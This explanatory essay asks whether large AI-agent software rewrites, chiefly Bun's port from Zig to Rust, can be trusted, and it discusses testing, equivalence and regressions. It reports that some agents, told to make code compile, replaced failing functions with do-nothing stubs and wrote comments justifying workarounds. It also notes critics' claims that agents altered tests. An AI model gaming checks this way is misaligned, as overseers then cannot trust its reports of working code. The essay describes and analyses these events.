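# Can large software rewrites by AI agents be trusted in production infrastructure?

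## What a rewrite must preserve and what tests check

A software rewrite replaces a working program with a new one that should do the same job, often in a different programming language. Until recently, people wrote the new program by hand, and a large one could take years. AI agents now do much of this writing. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to edit files, compile the code, run the tests, read the errors and try again. In May 2026, agents translated Bun, a program of about half a million lines, into Rust in eleven days.

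Bun is a runtime, a program that executes other programs, in this case ones written in JavaScript. Node.js is the older runtime for the same language. A fault in a runtime can affect everything that runs on it, and Bun is widely used. Its creator, Sumner (2026), reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that its command-line tool is downloaded over 22 million times a month. Other software depends on operating systems, compilers and image decoders in the same way.

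A rewrite can be a port, which re-expresses each part of the old source in the new language, or a reimplementation, which starts from the old program's outward behaviour or its documentation. The author of a reimplementation may never have read the old code. Danjou, in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, describes his company's move of a command-line tool from Python to Rust as a port, "a translation, not a reinvention". Reviewers of a port can compare each old function with the new one, while reviewers of a reimplementation must rely mostly on comparing behaviour. A port also tends to keep the old program's bugs.

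### Why owners want to leave C, and why they stayed

In C, C++ and Zig (Bun's old language), the programmer must release memory at the right time and stay within its bounds. Two typical mistakes are a use-after-free, where the program keeps using memory it has already released, and a buffer overflow, where it writes past the end of the space it reserved. An attacker who controls the input can sometimes use either mistake to take control of the machine. Rust's compiler rejects code that breaks its memory rules, but in blocks marked "unsafe" it leaves some of them for the programmer to check.

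Bradley and Sastry, in *The Great Refactor*, cite estimates that around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ codebases come from memory errors. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, notes in *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* that these flaws have persisted even though manufacturers spent heavily on analysis, patching and training. The best data on the effect of changing languages comes from Android. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to CPO Magazine, and to below 20% in 2025, according to Vander Stoep (2025) in *Rust in Android*. Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++.

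That last comparison rests on a single Rust flaw, which Google caught before release, in about 5 million lines. The gap would still be enormous if the estimate were off by a factor of ten. But Android achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, and left much of the old code in place. US government advice is consistent with that approach. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls memory flaws a serious risk to critical infrastructure, and NSA (2025), CISA's partner in the guidance, adds that organisations can adopt memory-safe languages without rewriting all their existing code. The evidence for Rust is therefore strong, but most of it concerns new code written by people rather than half a million translated lines.

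The classic case against full rewrites is Joel Spolsky's essay *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000). It discusses Netscape, which went almost three years without a major release while its web browser was rewritten from scratch. Spolsky's main argument is that a rewrite discards knowledge held in the old code. A two-page function may be ugly because of its bug fixes: one for computers without Internet Explorer, one for low memory, and one for users who pull out the floppy disk halfway through. Each of those bugs took weeks of real use to surface, and the fixes are lost when the function is thrown away. He adds that a company cannot respond to its market during a rewrite. Rewrites were also expensive. In a security conference keynote, Wallach (2026) cited one industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line.

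Danjou accepts Spolsky's rule but argues that it doesn't apply to ports, because a port keeps the behaviour, the edge cases and the tests. This seems right if the translation is faithful. The fixes most at risk of being lost are those whose reason nobody wrote down, because they look like unnecessary code to a translator.

### Eight properties that users rely on

A runtime's users depend on more than correct results. Most of the examples below come from Bun. Several are faults that Sumner describes in its old Zig version, included because a property is easiest to notice when it fails.

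1. Documented behaviour. Node.js's documentation promises that a call to read a file delivers the file's contents, and a program that makes the call should get them under Bun as well.
2. Undocumented behaviour that others depend on. When Bun converted data in the UTF-16 text encoding to a string, it ignored a stray odd byte at the end. A program that reads slightly damaged files can rely on this leniency without its author knowing.
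3. Memory safety. If a JavaScript program reset a compression stream while another thread was still writing to it, Bun used memory that it had already released, and crashed.
4. Correct concurrency, meaning that parts of the program which run at the same time do not corrupt each other's data. Bun's garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, could read a message while another thread was halfway through changing it.
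5. Memory and time use over long runs. Every call to Bun's bundler, which packs a project's files together, left about 3 MB behind. After 2,000 calls the process held 6.7 GB.
6. Resistance to hostile input. A configuration file with tables nested 25,000 deep should produce an error message at worst, and never a crash.
7. Behaviour when something fails. If Bun could not get memory for the result of a password-hashing function, it never released the buffers with the password in them.
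8. Code that maintainers understand. Sumner says that anyone who understands the old Zig code understands the Rust that agents translated from it. Danjou says of his own tool that he can roughly follow the Rust and could not write it.

Undocumented behaviour is the hardest of these to specify, because nobody has listed it. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on everything it observably does, whatever its documentation promises. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* applies this to large migrations, where clients rely on details that the documentation expressly told them not to rely on. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) gives examples from compilers, including the order in which a hash table (a common structure for looking things up) returns its entries and the order in which a sorting routine leaves elements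 that count as equal. Neither order is guaranteed, and a rewrite in another language can change both at once by replacing the hash table and the sorting routine.

A rewrite may also need to change some of the original program's behaviour. Bun's owners wanted to keep its documented and undocumented behaviour but remove its crashes and leaks, which a perfectly equivalent program would reproduce. Fixes change observable behaviour too, so somebody has to judge, case by case, whether an old quirk was a bug or something users need.

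### What a test decides

A test consists of an input, a run of the program on that input, and a test oracle, which decides whether the result is right. In Bun's test for the nested configuration file, the input is the text with 25,000 levels, the run is a call to the parser, and the oracle is a line that requires the parser to stop with a particular error. This test failed during the port because the Rust parser used less stack space, the memory that nested calls consume, and read the whole file instead of stopping. The oracle was based on a limit of the old parser, which was not a real requirement.

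A test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the program's output is correct. Comparing the output with a stated expected value is precise but covers only one case, while checking that the program did not crash works for any input but proves little. In a rewrite, the old program can serve as the oracle because it produces an output for any input, though its bugs will make some of those outputs wrong.

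No test suite covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A function of two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10^38 input pairs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 10^22 years to test them all. Bun's large test suite makes about 1.4 million assertions on one Linux system. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many machine-generated inputs, and differential testing, which compares two programs on the same inputs, both cover more inputs, but still far from all of them.

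A test also misses anything its oracle does not check. One that checks only the bundler's output passes every time, even while the bundler leaks 3 MB. Bun's developers had many tests for memory leaks, but none caught this one. Tests also miss failures caused by conditions that never occur on the test machine. Prisma, a software company whose Prisma Compute service runs on Bun, found that a connection pool (a set of connections that a program keeps open for reuse) could not recover after a virtual machine paused and resumed, which few test machines do in the middle of a test.

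Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the first Rust version fixes, which gives some idea of how many bugs a test suite can miss. Some are as minor as miscoloured help text. But they all shipped in a version tested with the same kind of suite, so a port could pass that suite and have as many bugs of its own.

Programmers have two common measures of how thorough a suite is. Code coverage is the share of the program's lines (or branches) that the tests execute at least once. It shows which code no test has touched. It does not show that any oracle would notice if the code were wrong, as this Python function illustrates. It should return true only if a position lies inside a buffer of the given length, where positions count from 0:

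```python
def can_read(position, length):
    allowed = False
    if position <= length:
        allowed = True
    return allowed
```

Suppose the suite has two tests, which check that the function returns true for position 2 in a buffer of length 10 and false for position 12. Both pass, and together they execute every line and take both outcomes of the condition, so coverage is 100%. But the last valid position is 9, and the function also accepts 10. In C, reading at position 10 would be a memory-safety fault.

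Mutation testing measures the oracles as well. A tool makes small changes to the program, one at a time, and reruns the suite on each altered copy, or mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite "kills", meaning that at least one test fails. Here a tool might swap the first "False" for "True", swap the "True" for "False", or turn "<=" into ">=", and one of the two tests would catch each of those changes. If it turns "<=" into "<", both tests still pass, which shows that neither checks the boundary. A programmer who then adds a test for position 10 finds the fault. The function also accepts position −1 because a check is missing, but mutation testing seldom exposes such omissions because it works by altering existing code.

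### Why no tool can settle equivalence in general

No tool can replace sampling by correctly reporting, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike on every input. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem says that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Computing the same function as the old program is such a property.

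No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Given an old program A that returns an answer on at least one input, and any other program M, we can build a program B that runs M, discards the result, and then does exactly what A does. If M eventually stops, B is equivalent to A. If M runs forever, B never returns an answer, so it is not equivalent to A. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore be used to determine whether M stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every M.

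Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that always answers correctly for all programs, but it allows proofs about two particular programs. For example, algebra shows that "x + x" and "2 * x" agree for every integer, though no test could check every integer. Formal verification, the machine-checked proof that a program meets a precise specification, also works on particular programs. A tool can also give up on hard cases and still be right whenever it does answer. Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem does not apply to real computers because their memory is finite, but they have too many possible states to check one by one. For a rewrite, the difficulty is the labour of verification and producing the specification. Matching answers are also only part of what users need, because two programs can compute the same function while one of them leaks 3 MB of memory per call.

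### Writing got cheap faster than checking

Model usage for Bun's port cost about $165,000 at API prices before the merge, or about 31 cents per line of the old code, compared with $1,000 a line in Wallach's estimate. The two figures do not cover the same work, since Sumner's leaves out his own time, the years spent on the test suite, and all the team's checks after the merge. Still, the cost of the part of the job that used to stop people from starting has fallen by three orders of magnitude. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, which describes a port that came to 800,000 lines of production Rust, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

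Engineers cannot read code as fast as agents can write it. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* cites a Microsoft job advertisement that set the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", and calls the suggestion dangerously naive. An engineer with 160 working hours in the month would have to read 104 lines a minute, without a break, to see each line once. Danjou's port was far smaller and went in one command at a time, but it still took a month of review. *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives* (Smith, 2026) similarly concludes from another migration that generating code is becoming easier than proving that it works.

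These are practitioners' accounts, and none measures how much effort checking takes per line. Parts of checking have surely become easier too, since agents can write tests and review each other's changes, and rerunning an existing test suite takes little effort. It is harder for agents to know which behaviour is right, particularly where the old program's users depend on something nobody recorded. Some checks also need a long period of use, since a fault that appears after three weeks of real use may take three weeks to find.

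Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, has a project with the University of Bristol on translating C into Rust. ETN's *Tekoäly muuntaa Ubuntun koodin Rustiksi* reports that the project treats code from a language model as untrusted until someone has shown that it preserves the original program's behaviour. The researchers have three years to build a system that can show this.

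## The rewrite of Bun from Zig to Rust

Jarred Sumner published his account of the rewrite on 8 July 2026, eight weeks after the new code went into Bun's main branch. He begins by disclosing that he and others on the Bun team work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and bought Bun in December 2025, and that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the rewriting. The main evidence about the model's work therefore comes from the company that made it. Anthropic also depends on the result, because its coding tool Claude Code runs on Bun. Bun's source code and history are public, though, so outsiders can check much of Sumner's account.

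His most pointed critic, Andrew Kelley, isn't neutral either. Kelley created Zig, Bun's original language. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) writes that Bun used to give the Zig Software Foundation $60,000 a year, that the payments stopped after Bun's sale to Anthropic, and that he was glad to see Bun go.

The rewrite began as an experiment. Bun's developers kept fixing use-after-free errors and memory leaks one at a time, although they already ran the test suite on every change with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors while a program runs. Such errors are hard to avoid in Bun because its code constantly passes data between JavaScript objects, which are garbage-collected, and Zig objects, which aren't. Sumner had planned to adopt a strict house style for handling memory in Zig, but he wasn't looking forward to it and decided to spend a week testing whether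 Anthropic's new model could translate Bun into Rust instead.

On 5 May, Sumner told worried users that he would very likely throw all of the code away, heise's *AI Porting* reports. He merged it nine days later. He explained that within a few days a large share of the tests passed and the Rust code closely matched the Zig. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* ("rewrite it in Rust") is less forgiving and says that most of the trust people had in Bun is gone. The delay in publishing a promised blog post didn't help. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Sumner didn't want to say much while US export controls made Fable unavailable. Kelley suspects that the team used the delay to make improvements that would make the new version look better.

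### Preparing the translation

Before any agent wrote Rust, Sumner decided to translate everything at once, because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. He had come to prefer this approach after porting a JavaScript tool from Go to Zig by hand in Bun's early days. He also decided that the Rust would closely follow the Zig code and keep the same architecture. Turning it into more natural Rust could wait until version 1.4 had shipped.

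He then spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude wrote the results in a file called PORTING.md, which contained about 300 rules, according to BestHub's *Bun v1.3.14 Released*.

Memory needed a separate document because Rust code has to make clear how long each reference to a piece of memory stays valid. This period is called the reference's lifetime. In Zig, programmers know much of this without writing it in the code. Agents traced how the program used every field of every data structure and proposed lifetimes for the difficult ones. Two more agents looked for faults in each proposal, and the results went into a table, LIFETIMES.tsv, for later agents to consult. Another round of review checked the table against the guide for contradictions, and Sumner read over the result himself. It was worth having a person check the table,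 because a wrong entry could cause errors in every file that uses the field.

The trial run covered three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent (the implementer) wrote the Rust version, two adversarial reviewers looked for faults in it, and a fourth agent (the fixer) applied their findings. Nearly all of the later work used this loop.

### One implementer, two reviewers, one fixer

In adversarial review, a separate instance of the model has only the task of finding reasons why a change is wrong. Sumner's reason for the separation is familiar from human teams, where the person who wrote the code wants it merged. The reviewers saw the diff (the lines added and removed) but none of the implementer's reasoning. During the translation they must have had more than the new Rust code to work from, because in the trial they also checked that each Rust file behaved like its Zig original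 and followed the two documents.

One of the faults the reviewers caught would have freed the same memory twice. When Bun starts another program, it opens pipes to exchange data with it, and it closes them through libuv, a library written in C. Libuv keeps the pipe's memory address until the next turn of its loop, then calls a function that frees the memory. The new Rust code held the pipe in a Box, a container that frees its contents automatically at the end of the block. Rust would therefore have freed the memory while libuv still held the address, and libuv's later call would have freed it again. The code compiled because the Rust compiler can't check what a C library does with an address. The fix was to tell Rust not to free the pipe.

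Sumner says the reviewers caught "many" bugs, including this one, but he doesn't say how many they caught or estimate how many they missed. Both reviewers were instances of the same model, so they may tend to miss the same bugs.

When a fault kept recurring, Sumner usually changed the instructions that produced it and let the agents redo the work. This is a reasonable approach when the output is too large to correct by hand, but it only works for faults that somebody notices.

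### From 1,448 files to a program that ran

The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one working copy of the code, and one of them ran a Git command that set aside every agent's uncommitted changes. Another agent restored them, and then a third command wiped the working copy. Sumner banned every Git command except committing a specific file, and he banned compiling because it was too slow. He ended up running 64 agents at a time, 16 in each of four working copies.

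At its peak this arrangement produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute, though Sumner said none of it worked yet. Two reviewers checked each line before an agent committed it.

The next step was to get the Rust code to compile. Bun's Zig code had been a single unit, but the Rust version was to be split into about 100 crates, which Rust compiles separately. Crates can't depend on each other in a circle, so agents first had to work out where the code causing circular dependencies belonged and move it. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner used a script to save each crate's errors to a file, and the agents worked through them with the usual two reviewers and a fixer.

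Sumner had asked the agents to get all the crates to compile, and some did so by replacing the functions that had errors with stubs, which have the right name but do nothing useful. Others wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the problem stopped within a few hours. The later stages carried a similar risk because the agents' target was to pass tests, and code that passes a test without doing the full job is much harder to spot than a stub.

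Once the errors were fixed, the program wouldn't link, and then it crashed as soon as it started. Agents collected the crash reports for each of Bun's commands and fixed the crashes in turn. They then ran the test files in random batches of about 100. Some tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times, even with limits on memory and processor use.

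The last stage took place on the servers that test Bun on each platform. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. All tests passed on Linux a day and a half later, and Windows took longest.

### What the team knew at the merge

Sumner merged the port on 14 May, 11 days after he started. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and the merge added 1,009,272 lines. On Debian Linux the suite ran 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions, and every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner says that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests, and that he checked by hand that the tests were running. He also tried several commands on his own machine. He writes that he was then confident enough to commit to Rust, but not yet to release the port.

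There is less test evidence for some platforms than for Linux. The Windows run had 1,007,544 assertions, 27% fewer than the Linux run. Sumner's chart of test runs also shows that build 54012 passed on all six platforms, but several later builds failed before build 54202 passed and was merged. Sumner doesn't say whether new changes caused those failures or some tests give different results from one run to the next.

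Sumner read "a lot" of the Zig and Rust code side by side, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions and enforcing the guides. He doesn't claim to have read every added line, which would have required reading 64 lines a minute, day and night, for 11 days.

Some critics say that the port passed because the agents changed the tests. This could be true even if, as Sumner claims, no tests were skipped or deleted. heise mentions the complaint without giving examples. On the forum Hacker News, one user, q3k, links to one change in the pull request (the package of proposed changes that Sumner merged) and says that it adds a short pause to a test. Such a pause can be harmless if the test assumed a speed that no user needs, but it can also hide a timing fault in the new program.

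heise reports that the merge touched 2,188 files and deleted about 4,000 lines. Git records an edited line as one deletion and one addition, so the merge changed or removed at most about 4,000 existing lines across tests and all other files. The agents therefore can't have rewritten the test suite wholesale, but the deletion count wouldn't include small additions such as a pause.

Sumner's example also suggests that at least one test may have changed for a good reason. The test with 25,000 nested levels failed because the new parser no longer ran out of stack. The whole suite later passed, so either the test or the parser must have changed. Changing the test, for instance by nesting the input more deeply, would have been legitimate. However, there is no list of the tests that changed, with a reason for each.

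### Nineteen known regressions

By July the team knew of 19 regressions from the Zig version and had fixed them all. Sumner explains four kinds but doesn't say how many of the 19 belong to each. He writes that most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different.

One of them involves an assertion, a line that states a condition and stops the program if the condition is false. Developers usually work with a debug build of a program, which contains extra checks, while users get a faster release build. In Zig, "assert" is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates whatever is inside the brackets in every build. Rust's "debug_assert!" is a macro, an instruction that the compiler expands into code, and in a release build it expands into nothing. In simplified form, the old and new lines looked like this:

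```
assert(add_to_graph(file) == expected_position)          // Zig
debug_assert!(add_to_graph(file) == expected_position)   // Rust
```

The line adds a file to the graph that Bun's development server uses to update a web page when a programmer edits the code, and it checks that the file landed in the right place. The Rust release build omitted both the addition and the check, which broke live updating in certain projects that used React, a popular library for web pages. Live updating would still have worked in a debug build. Kelley complains in his essay about "abuse of assertions" in Bun's Zig code, though he doesn't say whether he means this practice of putting code the program needs inside them.

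The other case worth working through concerns a number. Bun keeps long filenames in a global list so that it needs to store each name only once. When the list fills up, it continues in overflow blocks. The Zig code gave each block a quarter of the list's basic size, which came to 2,048 names, so the basic size was 8,192. The Rust code gave each block 64. With 4,095 overflow blocks, the two ceilings are:

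- Zig: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 filenames
- Rust: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 filenames

These match the ceilings of 8.4 million and 270,272 that Sumner reports. A comment beside the 64 marked it as a placeholder for the real value until "Phase B". BestHub describes Phase A as drafting the files without compiling them, and Phase B as compiling and testing. After Phase B, the code compiled and passed its tests, but the 64 was still there.

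Some real projects have more than 270,272 filenames, and when they reached that ceiling, Bun tried to use one more block than the table had room for. This second mistake was already in the Zig version, but triggering it took 8.4 million filenames until the port mistakenly lowered the ceiling. Zig's release builds on macOS and Linux also left out the check for such errors, so they would have written past the end of the table, possibly corrupting memory. Rust keeps the check, so Bun crashed instead.

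The third published kind involves UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes. The Zig code ignored the extra byte, but the Rust function that replaced it panics, or deliberately stops the program. The team made the code ignore the byte again. The fourth kind is cosmetic. Bun marks coloured text with short codes such as "<r>", and in Zig the compiler replaced these codes before the program filled in any names. The Rust function replaced them afterwards, in the finished text, and mishandled a backslash at the end of a hyperlink, so the package "oxfmt" appeared on screen as "oxfmtr".

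The suite passed despite these faults, so no test had both triggered one of them and checked the result. A test for the placeholder would have needed more than 270,000 long filenames. Catching the UTF-16 fault would have required damaged text of an odd length, and catching the extra "r" would have required checking the text around a hyperlink in an interactive menu. The missing file in the graph appeared only with a release build, a React project and a particular sequence of edits. Few programmers would have thought of these tests beforehand, because the Zig version had nothing that could fail in these ways.

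Nineteen regressions in 535,496 lines is about one per 28,000 lines, which is impressively few. But the count includes only regressions people had noticed by early July, when the Rust version was available just as a preview build and inside a few products.

### Checks after the merge

Much of the checking happened after the merge. Backlist's *Bun now fuzzes every language parser 24/7 and routes repros to Claude* (2026) reproduces a post by Sumner from around 24 May about new round-the-clock fuzzing of Bun's parsers, the parts that read program text and configuration files. The fuzzer is coverage-guided, so it keeps inputs that reach new parts of the code and builds further inputs from them. When it finds a failure, it reduces the input to a small example and sends it to Claude, which proposes a fix for a person to review. By July it had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15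 proposed fixes. Fuzzers are good at finding crashes and hangs, but they miss cases where a parser misreads its input without failing, unless something compares the output with a correct answer.

Bun also went through 11 rounds of review by Claude Code Security, an Anthropic product, and the team addressed the findings. Sumner doesn't say what the findings were. Changelog's *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a third-party summary of Bun's code history, counts 36 reachable security issues that the team patched in the week of the merge. The summary doesn't include how many of these came from the Zig version, so we can't tell from the count whether the port made Bun more or less secure.

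The port's memory safety depends partly on how much of it is unsafe code. Sumner counts about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or 3.5%. Of these blocks, 78% are a single line, typically a call into a C library or an address received from C++. Short blocks are easier to inspect, but a wrong address used in one line can still corrupt data anywhere in the program. The bug that would have made Rust and libuv both free the same pipe occurred at this kind of boundary between Rust and C. Some of the unsafe lines will stay because Bun continues to use JavaScriptCore, a JavaScript engine written in C++.

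For a growing part of the code, the team now also uses Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and reports violations of the memory rules. The team had no such tool for the Zig code. Rust also made the team willing to make some repairs it had not made in Zig, such as the fix for the bundler's 3 MB leak. The developers never merged an earlier attempt in Zig because, without Rust's automatic clean-up, they weren't confident enough that it was right.

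### In Claude Code, then in general release

Claude Code has used the Rust port since version 2.1.181, released on 17 June, about a month after the merge. Its median start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, and Sumner writes that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison (2026) found the version number Bun 1.4.0 in his own copy of Claude Code, when the newest official release of Bun was still 1.3.14. This supports Sumner's statement that the new code had shipped. Prisma also launched its hosting service on the port, and reports that the port fixed the memory leaks and the connection pool's failure to recover after a pause.

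These are real workloads, and Claude Code's users would surely have noticed frequent crashes. But Claude Code is only one program, and a fault in a Bun function that it never calls could remain hidden no matter how many people use it.

The stable release followed on 20 August and contained far more than the port. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, claim over 2,900 fixed issues, 1,517 more passing tests from Node.js's own suite, and new functions for images, browser automation and scheduled jobs. They also rewrote the modules for the web protocols HTTP and HTTP/2 and changed how the JavaScript engine obtains memory. Willison (2026) noticed that the release notes played down the Rust rewrite.

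The port's effects are hard to judge because the release combined it with other changes. Bun 1.4 used 13% to 48% less memory in the team's server tests, and Claude Code's median processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. The notes attribute the processor savings to changes in garbage collection and memory allocation, which have no evident connection with Rust. Similarly, the July report attributed a speed gain of 2% to 5% to cross-language optimisation, which Kelley says Zig had always supported. He also points out that much of the work that shrank the program could have been done in Zig, and Sumner's report describes some of that work as separate from the translation. The disappearance of 128 old bugs is a more direct benefit of the port, at least where Rust's automatic clean-up removed them.

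The faults are just as hard to attribute. Sumner's notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), published on 4 September, report 202 fixed issues and label fifteen of them as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. On macOS, some computers on private networks couldn't find hostnames, and a command to delete a directory with its contents threw an error. The labels are probably incomplete, since one unlabelled entry describes an option that 1.3 ignored and 1.4.0 rejected.

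The notes don't give causes for these. Some may be translation errors that took three months to surface, and others may come from the rewritten modules or the upgraded JavaScript engine. One of the 15 involves converting an array that contains itself to text. The port probably didn't cause that one, because JavaScriptCore does the conversion and the agents didn't translate JavaScriptCore. The notes contain no similar evidence about most of the others. The port therefore caused at least 19 regressions, and possibly many more.

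A few entries in the 1.4.1 notes describe memory errors. Passing a buffer from a native add-on (an extension in a language such as C++) to another thread could free memory that was still in use. On Windows, closing the standard input at the wrong moment could corrupt memory and cause a crash later. The Rust version shipped with these faults, whether or not the Zig version also had them. Such faults are to be expected in a program with this many connections to C and C++.

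The next two releases are better evidence about Bun's new work than about the port. *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026), released one day after version 1.4.1, lists fixes for two regressions, a hang, an image-decoding fault and two rare crashes. Bun traces one of the regressions, which stopped programs built with the Elysia web framework from loading, to version 1.4.1, so the port can't have caused it. On 10 October, Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) announced 166 more fixes and a new type checker. Frequent fixes are normal for a runtime that gains features this quickly, and the totals alone can't show whether the translation was sound.

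### Can a suite that missed the old bugs vouch for the new code?

Kelley's main objection is that Sumner's reliance on the test suite is inconsistent with the need for a rewrite. If the suite can catch the faults in a million lines of unreviewed new code, it should also have caught the bugs in the Zig version, making the rewrite unnecessary. If it couldn't catch those bugs, Kelley sees no reason to trust it now.

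He overstates the claim he criticizes. Sumner cites adversarial review as well as the test suite, and says it would be impossible to ship a change of this size without regressions. "Unreviewed" is also too strong if review by agents has any value. But the objection still holds without the exaggeration, because any fault that remained after the last test passed was one the tests couldn't detect, and people had read only part of the code.

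The old bugs are still a poor measure of what share of new mistakes the suite catches. Bun's developers fix what their tests catch, so the bugs left in a released version are the ones the tests missed. The suite clearly caught many mistakes in the port, since 972 test files failed in the first complete run. Mutation testing of the Rust code could estimate the share, but Sumner doesn't report any.

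The best reply to Kelley is that a port is easier to get right than a new program, because it only has to do what the old program did. If both versions have the same bug, users are no worse off. Reviewers can also check the new code against the old source. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the project along related lines and stresses how much procedure surrounded the agents, including the guides, the trial, the reviewers and the work through one platform after another.

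The reply's defence applies to very few of the known regressions. The port's release build didn't add the file to its graph, and the port didn't accept 8.4 million filenames, ignore an odd byte or print "oxfmt" correctly. The Zig program did all of these. The defence covers only the faulty index at the end of the filename table, which the port copied faithfully. All four published kinds of regression are failures to do what the old program did, which is the easier standard proposed in the reply, and the test suite and the reviewers still missed them.

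The reply is right that the old program can be used to check the new one, but this check could have helped more than it did. Sumner describes no large-scale comparison in which both versions of Bun ran on the same inputs before the merge. Feeding damaged UTF-16 text to both would have exposed the odd-byte fault. Comparison could still have missed the placeholder, which only an unusually large project would have exposed, and the live-updating fault, which required a long sequence of edits.

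Kelley also disputes the claim in Sumner's report that, before the port, the team fuzzed Bun's runtime functions around the clock with Fuzzilli, a tool made for JavaScript engines. Kelley writes that the whole Bun team said in calls with his foundation that they weren't fuzzing anything, and he calls Sumner's claim an apparent fabrication. He gives no dates for the calls, so the fuzzing could have started after them. The parser fuzzing doesn't resolve the dispute because it's a separate effort that began after the merge. Sumner's account would mean that months of fuzzing left many memory errors in place, while Kelley's would mean that the Zig version was tested less than the report indicates and that the report is less reliable than it looks.

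The Bun team has since used a stricter check on another port. The type checker in version 1.4.3, a translation of Microsoft's, passes all 51,210 official conformance checks. Sumner writes that for a program this complex such tests "aren't enough", so the developers also deliberately misconfigured 72 well-known projects and ran both type checkers on each. Every error had to match in file, line, column and code.

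## Other rewrites by agents and the checks each relied on

Ladybird, a new web browser, applied a similarly strict rule to an entire port in February 2026. Its developers wanted to replace C++ with a memory-safe language and had already tried and abandoned Swift. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how Ladybird's founder used two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to port the front end of LibJS, the browser's JavaScript engine, to Rust.

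### LibJS: identical bytecode

The front end turns the text of a JavaScript program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the rest of the engine executes. A lexer splits the text into words and symbols, a parser arranges them into a syntax tree, and a code generator turns the tree into bytecode. The tree records, for example, that the multiplication in `a + b * c` comes first. Kling required the Rust version to produce the same trees and bytecode as the C++ version, byte for byte.

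This is much stricter than checking that JavaScript programs give the right results. If the Rust version kept a temporary value in slot 5 where the C++ version used slot 4, the program might still run correctly and pass every ordinary test, but the comparison would fail. The port also did not include the part of the engine that executes the bytecode, so a script that gets the same bytecode should behave as it did before, even in ways that no test checks.

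Kling chose what to port, in what order and what the Rust should look like, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. He then had different models review the code for mistakes, whereas Bun's reviewers were all instances of one model. The port took about two weeks and came to about 25,000 lines, a twentieth the size of Bun's Zig code. He estimates it would have taken him several months by hand, but doesn't give the cost of the models.

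The rewrite caused no regressions in the 52,898 tests of test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, or the 12,461 in Ladybird's own suite. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep, comparing their output on every script the pages loaded. This checked code that nobody would think to write as a test. He reports only the final result, so we don't know how many mistakes the comparison caught.

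The method needs complete and repeatable output, which a compiler's front end produces, but much of a runtime's behaviour depends on timing. Identical bytecode also doesn't rule out a memory leak or a crash on a hostile script. The Rust code had to copy details such as the C++ version's choice of slots, so it still reads like C++. Kling plans to simplify it once the developers are comfortable retiring the C++ version. That clean-up is also risky, because they may then have no old version to compare with.

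Ladybird's report for February (2026) says the Rust version was already the default on all platforms. By June, Kling was putting more weight on responsibility. In a passage Willison quotes, Kling writes that the people who introduce changes must be the ones "who will answer for the consequences".

### A C compiler tested against GCC

Agents had far more freedom in an experiment at Anthropic, also in February. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6, working without internet access, wrote a C compiler in Rust. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. This one was a reimplementation meant to be compatible with GCC, an established compiler.

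Each agent ran in an endless loop. It picked a task, claimed it by writing a small text file so no other agent would take it, merged its changes with the other agents' changes, and started again. No person or agent assigned tasks. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback the agents received, because he expected the agents to solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect. Over two weeks and almost 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

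The agents first worked through existing compiler test suites, and then through small open-source projects that the compiler had to build. They got stuck on the Linux kernel. It was one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference:

1. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
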